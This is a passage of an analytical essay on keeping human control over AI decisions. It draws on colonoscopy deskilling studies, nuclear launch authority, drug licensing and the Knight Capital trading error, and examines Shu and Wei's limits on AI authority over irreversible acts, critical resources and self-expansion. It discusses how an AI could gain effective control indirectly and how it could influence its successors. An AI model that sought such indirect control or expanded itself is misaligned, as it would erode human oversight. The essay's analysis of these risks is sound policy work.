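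The people who remain can also lose skill, which makes them less able to review the AI as well as to replace it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* argues that in ultrasound, people need to be competent without the tool to recognise when it is wrong. Shu and Wei do not measure any of these changes, but several medical studies have now examined the loss of skill.

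### Doctors' detection rates after using AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The centres then switched it on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared unassisted examinations from roughly the three months before the introduction and the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the software. Each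 of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of unassisted examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter might explain the fall, including the flow of patients. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues also had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

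Another of the study's results adds to the doubt. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before it was introduced. A change in the patients would be the simpler explanation for both falls, though it is possible that the doctors lost more skill in three months than the AI could make up for. This is only weak evidence, because the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% was not statistically significant after adjustment. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

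*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study. Other research on colonoscopy has not reproduced the result. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed for three years a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI, and doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve.

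Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggested that the software in the Japanese study might be distracting doctors with trivial growths, because the examinations without AI had found more invasive cancers (31 compared with 16 in groups of equal size). In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answered that these cancers averaged about 20 millimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients had probably differed in ways the study did not measure. They also agreed that the methods used in research on deskilling vary too much for firm conclusions.

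The most direct test comes from Norway, where researchers introduced the AI and then took it away. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after its use. They counted examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates can't be compared directly with the Polish ones.

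| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Poland, the examinations with and without AI in the last two columns took place in the same months. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of detection after the AI was removed were 7% lower than at the start, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. That interval is consistent with some loss of skill, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate. Mori worked on both studies. They could both be right if doctors became less alert only to very small growths, which the Norwegian measure excludes.

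On balance, the evidence for lost skill in colonoscopy is weak. It is also of little use for predicting the effects of full delegation, such as when a bank lets a model decide on loans and its loan assessors get no practice. All these doctors still performed examinations themselves, and the software only pointed things out.

Organisations adopt AI tools before they know whether the tools deskill their staff. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, the American health service for veterans compared 42 facilities that received the software with 97 that did not. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The service then decided to buy it for every facility, although the study's first author, Jason Dominitz, still regards deskilling as an open question.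 The purchase is easy to defend, since the benefit was clear and the harm was speculative. But once every facility has the software, the service no longer has a comparison group of doctors working without it.

### The value of keeping the option open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a similar problem in environmental policy. A government considering whether to dam a valley can build now, which it cannot undo, or wait, and while it waits it may learn how much the valley is worth. Arrow and Fisher showed that the possibility of learning makes preservation more valuable, even to a decision-maker who does not mind risk. Comparing only the average benefits of building and not building leaves this value out.

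The bank faces the same kind of choice when it dismisses its assessors. Suppose it delegates lending to a model this year and will know by year-end whether the model is faulty. Keeping a small team of assessors for the year costs $1 million. If the model proves faulty, a bank with the team can return to human decisions at a loss of $2 million. A bank without it loses $10 million while it hires and trains people. If the model is sound, neither bank loses anything more.

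| Chance that the model is faulty | Expected cost with the team | Expected cost without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.1 million | $0.5 million |
| 12.5% | $1.25 million | $1.25 million |
| 20% | $1.4 million | $2.0 million |

The team is worth keeping as long as the chance of a fault is above

cost of the team / (loss without it − loss with it) = 1 / (10 − 2) = 12.5%

If the estimated chance of a fault is below that level, the bank does better to dismiss the team and take the risk. If the model works well for years, the estimate should fall, and at some point dismissing the team becomes the sensible decision.

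The team helps only if the bank notices the fault. If the bank would notice only half of all faults, the team saves half as much on average and the threshold doubles to 25%. Faults in lending can go unnoticed because wrongful refusals do not appear in a bank's loss figures. The threshold also doubles if the assessors have lost enough skill that returning to human decisions costs $6 million instead of $2 million. Keeping assessors on staff without giving them cases to decide may therefore be of very little use.

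Losses to outsiders lower the threshold, as they do for the review of single cases. If borrowers would lose a further $8 million while a bank without a team rebuilt its staff, keeping the team would be worthwhile for society whenever the chance of a fault was above 6.25%.

### Whether AI makes reversal cheaper

AI might reduce the cost of taking decisions back. A coding agent could rewrite the connections between a bank's software and a new model, or restore the old application forms. Software could also train new assessors on thousands of past cases and correct their mistakes immediately. In the example, if such tools cut the loss without a team from $10 million to $4 million, the threshold would rise from 12.5% to 50%, and few banks would have reason to keep a team.

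This argument is stronger for changing suppliers than for ending delegation. The keyboard is a precedent. David mentions that Apple's IIc had a built-in switch that instantly converted its keyboard from QWERTY to something close to Dvorak. The switch cut the cost of changing the equipment almost to zero, but people still had to learn to type again. QWERTY may also have been good enough that most of them had no reason to bother.

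The evidence on training is mixed. The Japanese researchers cite a study by Orzeszko and colleagues in which using AI during initial colonoscopy training improved the quality of trainees' later work. In Norway, however, inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but once it was removed they showed no significant gain after adjustment for differences between patients. The Norwegian software was designed to find polyps, not to teach. A tool built for training might do better, provided the bank still had someone who could judge whether the new assessors were competent.

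### Testing whether a bank can still decide without AI

The RAND researchers recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, and the colonoscopy studies suggest how. The Norwegian design requires measuring people's skill before the AI is introduced, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it has declined. Afterwards, a bank could adapt the Polish centres' schedule by picking random days on which assessors decide a batch of applications before they see the model's score. This would measure the assessors' skill and give them practice.

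The test needs a large sample. Suppose assessors used to catch 30% of the loans that later went bad. The bank would need about 1,250 bad loans in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 25% at the 5% significance level. A drill with 50 files would detect only a very large fall. The bank could add old loans with known outcomes to the batch instead of waiting years for new ones to fail, but it would still learn nothing about the applicants it had refused.

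Besides testing its assessors' skill, the bank should turn the model off for a day, using the people and access rights named in its exception procedure, and record how long it takes for the first applicant to receive a decision. It should also check that assessors can find the information they need and that other software accepts their decisions. Replacing the model with a competitor's for a day is a separate test of whether the bank can change supplier.

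Volume may be the hardest obstacle. If an assessment takes 20 minutes, ten assessors can handle 240 applications in an eight-hour day, and a bank that receives 10,000 a day would need more than 400 assessors. A credible plan for taking decisions back has to specify which applications people would decide and what would happen to the rest. The bank might delay them, or fall back on a simple published rule that its staff understand. Sending them to another company's model would let the bank leave its supplier, but its staff still wouldn't be making those decisions.

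## Deployment friction in earlier high-risk technologies

Organisations would have less need to take decisions back from AI if they handed them over slowly enough to find the mistakes first. Shu and Wei argue that societies had that time with earlier dangerous technologies. Nuclear energy, heavy industry, pharmaceuticals and financial leverage could all do great harm, but anyone who wanted to use them needed money, facilities, specialists and usually permission. These obstacles are examples of deployment friction, which is the cost, delay and scarcity that make it hard to go from having a capability to using it widely. Shu and Wei think AI faces little of it.

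Friction can affect how fast a technology spreads, how many actors have it, and who within each actor may decide to use it. Friction that slows a technology's spread can also concentrate control over it. A $100 million licence fee for lending models, for example, would slow their spread but leave the market to the few suppliers able to pay. Evidence of friction in earlier technologies therefore helps an argument about concentration only if we know which of these effects that friction had.

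### The friction ratio

Shu and Wei define friction as a ratio and use it to predict how many decisions a person or system will make:

friction ratio = cost of reliable execution / cost of generating a decision

decisions next period = decisions now + α × capability budget / friction ratio

where α is a positive constant. They say that many earlier technologies had ratios far above 1, because creating a capability was much easier than deploying it on a large scale. The atomic bomb roughly fits. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the United States had spent $1.58 billion by the end of 1945 on Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced the fissile material, and $74 million on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Production cost 21 times as much as design.

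For AI the ratio can move the wrong way. Suppose a bank used to spend $50 deciding on a loan and $10 issuing it, and AI and other software cut both costs:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding on a loan | $50 | $0.05 |
| Issuing it | $10 | $1 |
| Friction ratio | 0.2 | 20 |
| Total cost per loan | $60 | $1.05 |

The bank can now complete a loan for less than 2% of the old cost, so it has a strong reason to make more loans. But the friction ratio has risen a hundredfold because the cost of deciding fell faster than the cost of issuing. The equation therefore predicts that decisions will grow a hundred times more slowly for the same capability budget. Shu and Wei assume that the ratio falls because software makes execution cheaper. They overlook AI's most obvious effect, which is to lower the cost of deciding. The total cost per completed decision would be a better measure.

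The equation also cannot represent cases where friction stopped a technology, such as the nuclear weapons programmes that several countries started and then abandoned. Even with a ratio of 1,000, the number of decisions grows every period and never levels off. The historical claim therefore needs its own evidence.

### Why so few states have nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons look like the best case for the premise because the material for a bomb is extremely hard to make, but the people who knew most about that obstacle in the 1960s expected it to fail. President Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. He was relying on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who expected eight new nuclear states by 1973 and thought the cost of acquiring weapons might then fall by a factor of two to five (Lavoy, 2004, *Predicting Nuclear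 Proliferation*). In January 1965 a presidential committee warned that the world was approaching a point of no return, according to the Council for a Livable World.

McNamara's study estimated how long various countries would need before a first test. Some of the estimates can now be set against what happened:

| Country | Years to a first test, as estimated in 1963 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | Tested in 1964 |
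| Canada | 1–2 | Never built a weapon |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Never built a weapon |
| Israel | 2–3 | Widely believed to have had weapons by the late 1960s |
| India | 4–5 | Tested in 1974 |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Never built a weapon |
| Japan | 5–6 | Never built a weapon |

Of the eight countries McNamara expected to acquire nuclear weapons, only China and Israel had done so by 1973. India followed a year later, and South Africa built six weapons before dismantling them. The other four (Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany) never acquired any. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) count nine nuclear-armed states today. Yusuf (2016) remarks in *Nuclear Futures* that few questions in international security have been studied so closely and forecast so poorly.

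The table suggests that scarcity was not the main barrier to building nuclear weapons. McNamara thought Canada could test a bomb sooner than any country except China, but rated its motivation "very low". In 1985, American intelligence agencies concluded that governments had wanted nuclear weapons less than analysts once thought, and that the costs of a programme had risen while the expected gains had shrunk. Scarcity mattered more for poorer countries. McNamara put Brazil and Egypt more than ten years from a test, and a 1966 intelligence estimate judged that Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa would all need substantial outside help, though it underestimated South Africa. Cost could also deter rich countries. Thomas Reed, a former American air force secretary, said Sweden and Switzerland had stopped early because development cost too much, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

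Governments created some of this friction on purpose. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere left countries free to test underground, which McNamara told Congress was more expensive, harder and slower. American intelligence analysts doubted that the extra expense would deter anyone, although the CIA expected the ban to work as a political and psychological deterrent. Many experts credit the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states to nine instead of 25, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The treaty's effect is difficult to separate from that of American security guarantees, which gave West Germany and Japan less reason to want their own weapons. Brookings' *Will Putin’s invasion spur nuclear proliferation?* notes that outside powers also forced Iraq, Libya and Syria to halt their programmes.

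McNamara could see which countries would soon be able to build a bomb, but he overestimated how many would. Shu and Wei reason similarly when they infer from the low cost of deploying AI that organisations will give it more and more authority. Their inference may still be right, because the cost pressure described earlier gives firms a motive that Canada lacked, but cheap deployment alone does not establish it.

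Friction kept nuclear weapons rare by keeping them in a few hands, which is also a form of concentration. Russia and the United States have about 83% of the world's 12,187 warheads, according to RBC-Ukraine's *SIPRI sounds the alarm* (2026), which leaves roughly 2,100 for the other seven nuclear states. Even so, hardly anyone would prefer 25 nuclear states for the sake of a more even distribution.

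### Who can order a launch

In the United States, controls on nuclear weapons moved authority up the chain of command. In the early 1960s thousands of American weapons were stationed in Europe, some assigned to allied forces. The National Security Archive's *JFK Wondered Whether Control of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Assigned to NATO Allies* describes how Kennedy stopped sending more until there were plans to fit them with locks, partly for fear that an ally might seize one. In June 1962 he ordered locks for every weapon sent to NATO commands.

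The order, which survives as the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), came with a memorandum by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. The most advanced locks would keep a weapon inoperable until someone entered a numerical code. Wiesner thought the locks would probably be decisive against a single deranged soldier and would deter unauthorised use by troops in a crisis, but there was no guarantee that they would make a captured weapon useless. He also pointed out that any level of command could hold the code. If the American officer guarding the weapon held it, readiness and control would be unchanged. An inspector who confirmed that every weapon had a lock would still not know who could use it.

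Other controls apply to people. Anyone with access to an American nuclear weapon must be accompanied by a second person trained to notice an incorrect or unauthorised act, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, and missile crews cannot launch without a code from outside. In missile silos, the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both, as The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains.

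None of these rules applies to the decision to launch. The president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024). Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the same report considers doubts about legality more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. In the RAND model's terms, the decisive coalition has one member, even though carrying out a launch takes many people.

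The usual justification for letting the president alone order a nuclear launch is that there is no time to consult a committee. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, described the system as "designed for speed and decisiveness". A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. After allowing for detection and transmission, some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

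But speed does not explain how the rule began. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces it to a 1948 policy paper, written when nuclear bombs travelled by aircraft and the Soviet Union had not yet tested one. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, says President Truman introduced the practice to restrain American generals. Fast missiles later gave a new reason to keep it, but that reason applies to only some of the situations the rule covers. A president who strikes first faces no incoming missiles and could consult Congress, yet needs no more approval than in an emergency. Even under attack, the president could wait, because American submarines would probably survive.

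Shu and Wei cite nuclear command as a system that prevents a single opaque point of failure from causing irreversible harm. This fairly describes the crews and the locks, but at the top of the system one person can order a launch. A bank would have the same arrangement if it required two employees to release each large payment but let one executive, or one model, decide which payments to make. Whether two-person approval can restrain an AI system therefore depends partly on where in the process it is required.

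### Licensing medicines

Governments can add friction to a technology that would otherwise spread quickly, as they have with medicines. In 1937 an American company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded the next year by requiring manufacturers to send evidence of a new drug's safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the agency did not object within 60 days, or up to 180 if it extended the deadline, the company could sell the drug.

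The German company Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957. By the time it withdrew the drug four years later, thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 children worldwide. An American firm applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the review period each time. The drug never went on sale there. This friction worked because one official was persistent, but it did not cover what the firm called clinical investigation, which then needed no approval. The firm had already given thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors for that purpose, and American authorities identified 17 affected births.

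A 1962 law required companies to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling a new drug, which they could previously sell unless the agency objected. They also had to prove that the drug was effective as well as safe, and notify the agency before testing it on people.

The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market had fallen from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 afterwards. The law was not the only cause, since a 1978 comparison by Henry Grabowski and colleagues found that the productivity of drug research also fell in Britain, though by less. Some of the missing drugs would have been useless, but others would have saved lives. When Congress let the FDA charge companies fees from 1992 and hire more reviewers, approvals became much faster, and the evidence requirement stayed in place. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated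 in 2008 that this had saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn as unsafe had led to the loss of at most 56,000. These estimates depend on how much each drug helped, but the upper limit on the harm is well below the lowest estimate of the benefit.

The public rarely notices the harm caused by delay, because nobody can identify the patients whom an unapproved drug would have saved. Creditworthy applicants whom a bank wrongly refuses are similarly hard to identify.

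Licensing also gave a single agency control over which drugs doctors can prescribe, and companies must now pay for large trials before they can sell a drug. This made medicines safer but helped to concentrate the industry. Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1990 that FDA regulation had sharply reduced research productivity at smaller American drug companies, while some of the largest gained because they faced less competition.

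### Electric motors in factories

Nobody designed the friction that slowed factory electrification. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of the century. Their share rose to just over half around 1920 and more than three quarters by 1929. Paul David, whose study of QWERTY appeared in the previous section, examined the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

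A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts running under the ceilings. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, so owners built factories with several floors and put the machines that needed the most power closest to the engine. Replacing the steam engine with one big electric motor kept this layout and saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-storey factories and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this required redesigning buildings and retraining workers, and many old factories were still profitable. Growing industries, which were putting up new buildings anyway, adopted individual motors first.

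This delay protected workers and neighbours only by chance. It gave them no extra say over how owners used the motors, and it ended when the buildings wore out. It also did little to stop control of the electricity supply from becoming concentrated as the use of motors spread. Thousands of factory owners could buy a motor, but they increasingly bought their electricity from large power companies instead of generating it. By 1932 eight holding companies controlled nearly three quarters of the investor-owned American electricity industry, and in 1935 Congress passed a law to break up such groups.

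### Automated trading and clearing houses

Trading software had removed most accidental friction from share dealing well before modern AI. The American broker Knight Capital discovered what that meant on 1 August 2012. Its computers received 212 small customer orders and, in trying to fill them, bought and sold 397 million shares in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the American securities regulator, gives the sequence:

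- Knight stopped using a piece of trading code in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the function that told this code when an order was complete, and did not test the code again.
- In late July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. Knight had no rule requiring a second technician to check.
- The new software reused a signal that had once activated the old code. When orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server after the market opened, the old code sent out trades continuously, since nothing told it to stop.

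Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails about a related error before trading began, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw a large position building up in an internal account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders, and the monitoring software did not display it. Knight's unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit, and the firm lost over $460 million.

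A colleague checking the eighth server would have cost almost nothing. Knight lost an average of about $10 million for every minute people spent looking for the fault. Human review failed there partly because software could do damage faster than anyone could understand it, which is the condition Shu and Wei have in mind. The regulator already required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, but Knight's fell short. The regulator fined Knight $12 million, and the losses had brought the firm close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Within a year of the error, Knight had merged with a larger trading firm.

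Exchanges have restored some friction with circuit breakers, which suspend trading automatically when prices move too far. They adopted them after American share prices fell by more than a fifth on 19 October 1987. Under the current American rules, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 index stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends it for the day. These rules halted the market four times in March 2020. They slow all traders equally, whatever their wealth, and give nobody discretion over whether to stop. They would not have stopped Knight, whose trades moved the prices of particular shares without bringing down the whole index.

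A badly set circuit breaker can worsen a market fall. On 4 January 2016, China introduced one that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market at 7%. The two thresholds were so close that investors had reason to sell as the first approached, before the second closed the market. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities suspended the scheme.

Clearing houses deal with a different risk, that the other party to a trade will fail to pay. A clearing house steps between buyer and seller, collects deposits from both and honours the trade if either defaults. Forty banks that all trade directly with one another have 780 trading relationships, which a clearing house reduces to 40. After the 2008 financial crisis, G20 leaders agreed to send standard derivatives through clearing houses. This made the failure of any one bank less dangerous to the rest,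 but it also made the clearing houses too important to be allowed to fail.

Clearing houses hold authority as well as risk. In January 2021, when small investors were buying shares in the retailer GameStop, the American clearing house for shares told the broker Robinhood to deposit about $3 billion more. It later reduced the demand, but Robinhood had stopped its customers from buying GameStop and several other shares. Many of those customers had probably never heard of the clearing house whose demand led to the ban. Shu and Wei list financial clearing among the arrangements that avoid a single point of failure, but clearing works by creating one and guarding it carefully.

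### Friction on entry and friction on use

The cases suggest that the concentrating effect of friction depends on whether it raises the cost of entering the market or the cost of each decision. Suppose suppliers of lending models could earn $400 million between them. If entry costs $10 million, up to 40 suppliers can recover that cost. If a requirement raises the entry cost to $100 million, at most four can. If entry stays at $10 million but a mandatory check on every loan reduces the suppliers' combined earnings by $100 million, up to 30 can. Both measures cost money and slow the use of AI, but the check on each loan leaves room for far more suppliers.

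The need to build enrichment plants or run drug trials is a barrier to entry, which has kept many actors out and strengthened those that got in. Circuit breakers and the two-person rule add friction to use, so they can slow an actor that already has the technology. For limiting concentration, friction on use is generally preferable, unless the technology is so destructive that even a few more holders would be intolerable.

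The effects of friction also depend on whether it was deliberate. Accidental friction, such as the ceiling shafts in old factories, delays harmless and harmful uses alike and fades as engineers find ways around it. Deliberate friction can target the step that would be hardest to undo, but someone has to maintain it, as Knight's unconnected limit shows. People who benefit from speed will keep asking for such friction to be removed, and sometimes they will be right, as they were about the slow drug approvals of the 1980s.

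Deliberate friction is easier to add where some accidental friction remains. Treaty inspectors can monitor uranium enrichment because it takes large plants and unusual equipment, and drug regulators have leverage over companies that want to sell through pharmacies. Anyone who has a copy of a model's parameters can duplicate them without a comparable facility or sales channel. The most convincing part of Shu and Wei's contrast is that AI lacks some of the friction that slowed earlier technologies and also offers fewer places to attach new controls.

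### The friction that AI still faces

AI does have physical bottlenecks. Developers need enormous numbers of advanced chips to train a leading model. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits on these chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. Data centres need electricity, and new power plants and grid connections can take years to build. The United States has also added deliberate friction by restricting chip exports to China since 2022, although it has changed the rules several times.

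Nearly all of this friction is on entry. It limits who can train a leading model and how many agents they can run at once, but it hardly affects a bank that wants a model to score 10,000 loan applications a day. AI therefore combines expensive entry at the top of the market with cheap use below it, much as electricity did once power stations were large and motors were small. Shu and Wei are right that friction on use has fallen, but friction on entry could concentrate power just as much. Open models weaken this effect because their developers have already paid for the training.

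Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than its capabilities will, although they expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, so cures will arrive more slowly than candidate drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the use of AI in safety-critical work lags decades behind its invention.

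The British finance survey fits this view well, since most firms had deployed AI agents but very few gave them much autonomy. Firms could easily buy the technology but could not easily change who makes decisions. As with electric motors, early adoption figures are a poor guide to how far organisations have rebuilt themselves around the technology.

Other evidence points to a much faster change. Electric motors took about two decades to go from under 5% of factory power to half. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude came to lead about a quarter of the company's research and development within six months. Anthropic is an extreme case, since it makes the product, employs people who know it well and works mostly in software, where there is no factory equipment to replace. Upstart's largely automated lending may be stronger evidence. Upstart was a new company that built its lending around models from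 the start, so it did not have to persuade branch managers to give up their authority. Growing industries were also the first to electrify. Lending decisions can move to software even if a cautious, established bank keeps its loan officers, provided its customers move to a lender that has none.

Kapoor and colleagues do not treat bottlenecks as permanent either. They start by identifying a bottleneck, then ask whether it could be eased, for example by making drug testing faster. They criticise people who would preserve existing institutions for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Their position is reasonable for medicines and cars, but it means that slow institutions are not a lasting safeguard against concentration of power. Some delays will be removed because they were wasteful, and pressure to cut the cost of review gives firms a reason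 to call the rest wasteful too.

How quickly the remaining friction could disappear depends on its source. A factory owner in 1900 who wanted the full benefit of electricity had to put up a new building. A bank that already runs AI agents under close supervision has done most of the technical work and can widen the agents' authority by changing their permissions. The remaining constraints are the bank's own caution, its liability for mistakes and its regulator's requirements.

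## Technical limits on irreversible acts, critical resources and self-expansion

A bank that can widen its AI agents' authority by changing their permissions can also use those permissions to keep that authority narrow. Shu and Wei base their safety proposal on this. They would deny AI systems authority over irreversible decisions, critical resources and the systems' own expansion, however well the systems perform. They expect AI to make mistakes and want people to be able to repair those mistakes.

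### Why nobody can prove that a system is always right

Shu and Wei consider universal correctness an unrealistic goal for AI that works in changing conditions, reasons in ways people cannot inspect and acts through other software. They still consider mathematical proof useful for narrow, well-defined tasks. Saltzer and Schroeder took a similar view of computer security in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Designers could prove that a system prevents every unauthorised act only by showing that they had anticipated every possible threat. Nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder recommended principles that make flaws fewer and less serious.

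Testing cannot replace proof when the acceptable failure rate is tiny. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Engineers who ran one copy continuously would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

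A bank can run simulated payments much faster than that. To be 95% confident that its software makes a disastrous error less than once in a million payments, it needs about three million test payments without such an error. But the simulated payments have to resemble real ones, including frauds that nobody has invented yet, and the bank has to start the count again whenever the supplier releases a new model.

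### How small risks add up

If each of N independent actions has a probability p of causing an irreversible loss, then

chance of at least one loss = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of a million independent actions carries a one-in-a-million risk of loss, the chance of at least one loss is about 63%. The average number of losses is one, but there is a 37% chance of none.

Suppose the bank wants to bring the 63% down to 1%. It could make each action a hundred times safer, so that one in 100 million goes wrong, but confirming this would take about 300 million tests without a failure. Or it could keep the same model and let it take only 10,000 irreversible actions instead of a million. The second option requires no improvement in the model and no proof about its behaviour, which is the best argument for limiting its authority. The risk falls to 1% only if the 10,000 actions are no riskier than average.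 A bank that kept people on the easy cases and automated the dangerous ones would gain much less.

Some data suggest that few agent actions are irreversible, so checking only those would take people far less time than checking everything. In the study of agents described earlier, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, the single steps in which an agent uses other software. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. At five minutes each, checking the irreversible calls would take about 670 hours, compared with more than 83,000 hours for the whole sample. But if the same share applied to the billion decisions that agents made inside Anthropic in August 2026, eight million would need checking, which is a month of full-time work for more than 4,000 people.

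The 0.8% is also a rough measure of the irreversible acts Shu and Wei have in mind. Claude classified the calls and counted an email to a customer as irreversible, although most such emails do little harm. It judged each call separately, so it could not detect a series of harmless steps that together did something irreversible.

The 63% depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that all million actions come from one model, which has a one-in-a-million chance of having a hidden flaw. If the flaw exists, every action fails, and otherwise none do. The chance of any loss falls from 63% to one in a million, but if losses occur, all million occur together. The expected number of losses is still one. A bank could probably absorb one mistaken payment in most years, but probably not a million at once.

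Shared errors therefore make losses rarer and larger. Shu and Wei predict that risk will rise as actions come to depend on one another. This is right for a different kind of dependence, in which one error causes the next. If an agent wrongly freezes a company's account, other software may reject the company's payroll, and employees may then miss their rent. In the formula, the first error raises p for the later actions.

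### The three boundaries

The first boundary covers irreversible decisions, which Shu and Wei define as those with a large expected cost of reversal, whether physical, strategic, legal, financial or political. Their examples include the use of force, binding legal judgments and the shutdown of critical infrastructure. For these decisions, the share of AI outputs that take effect without substantive outside reversal must be zero. A bank's AI could recommend selling a borrower's home to recover a debt, but a person would have to examine the case and order the sale. Because the review has to be substantive, a manager who signs 200 such orders an hour would not meet the requirement. Shu and Wei don't specify how large the cost of reversal has to be, so each organisation would have to choose a threshold, and the cost pressure described earlier gives it a reason to choose a high one.

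Under the second boundary, no AI system may directly control critical resources, which include computing clusters, weapons, energy controls, capital accounts and privileged credentials (passwords or keys with unusually wide access). The bank's AI may calculate how much money to move out of its reserve account, but may not hold the credentials that move it. The word "directly" leaves a gap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people and other software can act on a model's outputs even when the model has no access of its own. If the treasurer sends whatever amount the AI proposes, the AI effectively controls the account.

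The third boundary limits self-expansion, meaning an AI system's authority to increase its own permissions, capability, connections or number of copies. This authority may grow no faster than a fixed rate, ε, unless someone outside approves. For example, a lending system that would work better with customers' medical records could ask for them but could not grant itself access.

AI systems that help to build their successors make self-expansion harder to define. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could reassure other countries that it won't use AI to trample on them. It considers a guarantee under which each system would refuse to help build its successor unless the successor carried the same guarantee. Nobody can yet steer AI behaviour reliably over one generation, let alone many. The guarantee would also have to resist later changes to the system's goals, but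 developers need to make such changes to correct mistakes. The same technique could also lock in bad principles.

A simpler method is to test each new model before it gets any authority. OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that must be complete before GPT-6 Astra and similar models can be used, even internally. This resembles the third boundary, except that the company that wants to use the model also approves it.

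### The stabilisation theorem

Shu and Wei's main theoretical result is that the three boundaries together keep the dominant actor human. If all three hold at all times, every AI system's control mass stays under a ceiling that is lower than the control mass of the human institution with the highest authority. They stress that this makes AI governable but not harmless, and that it does not require predicting everything a model might do.

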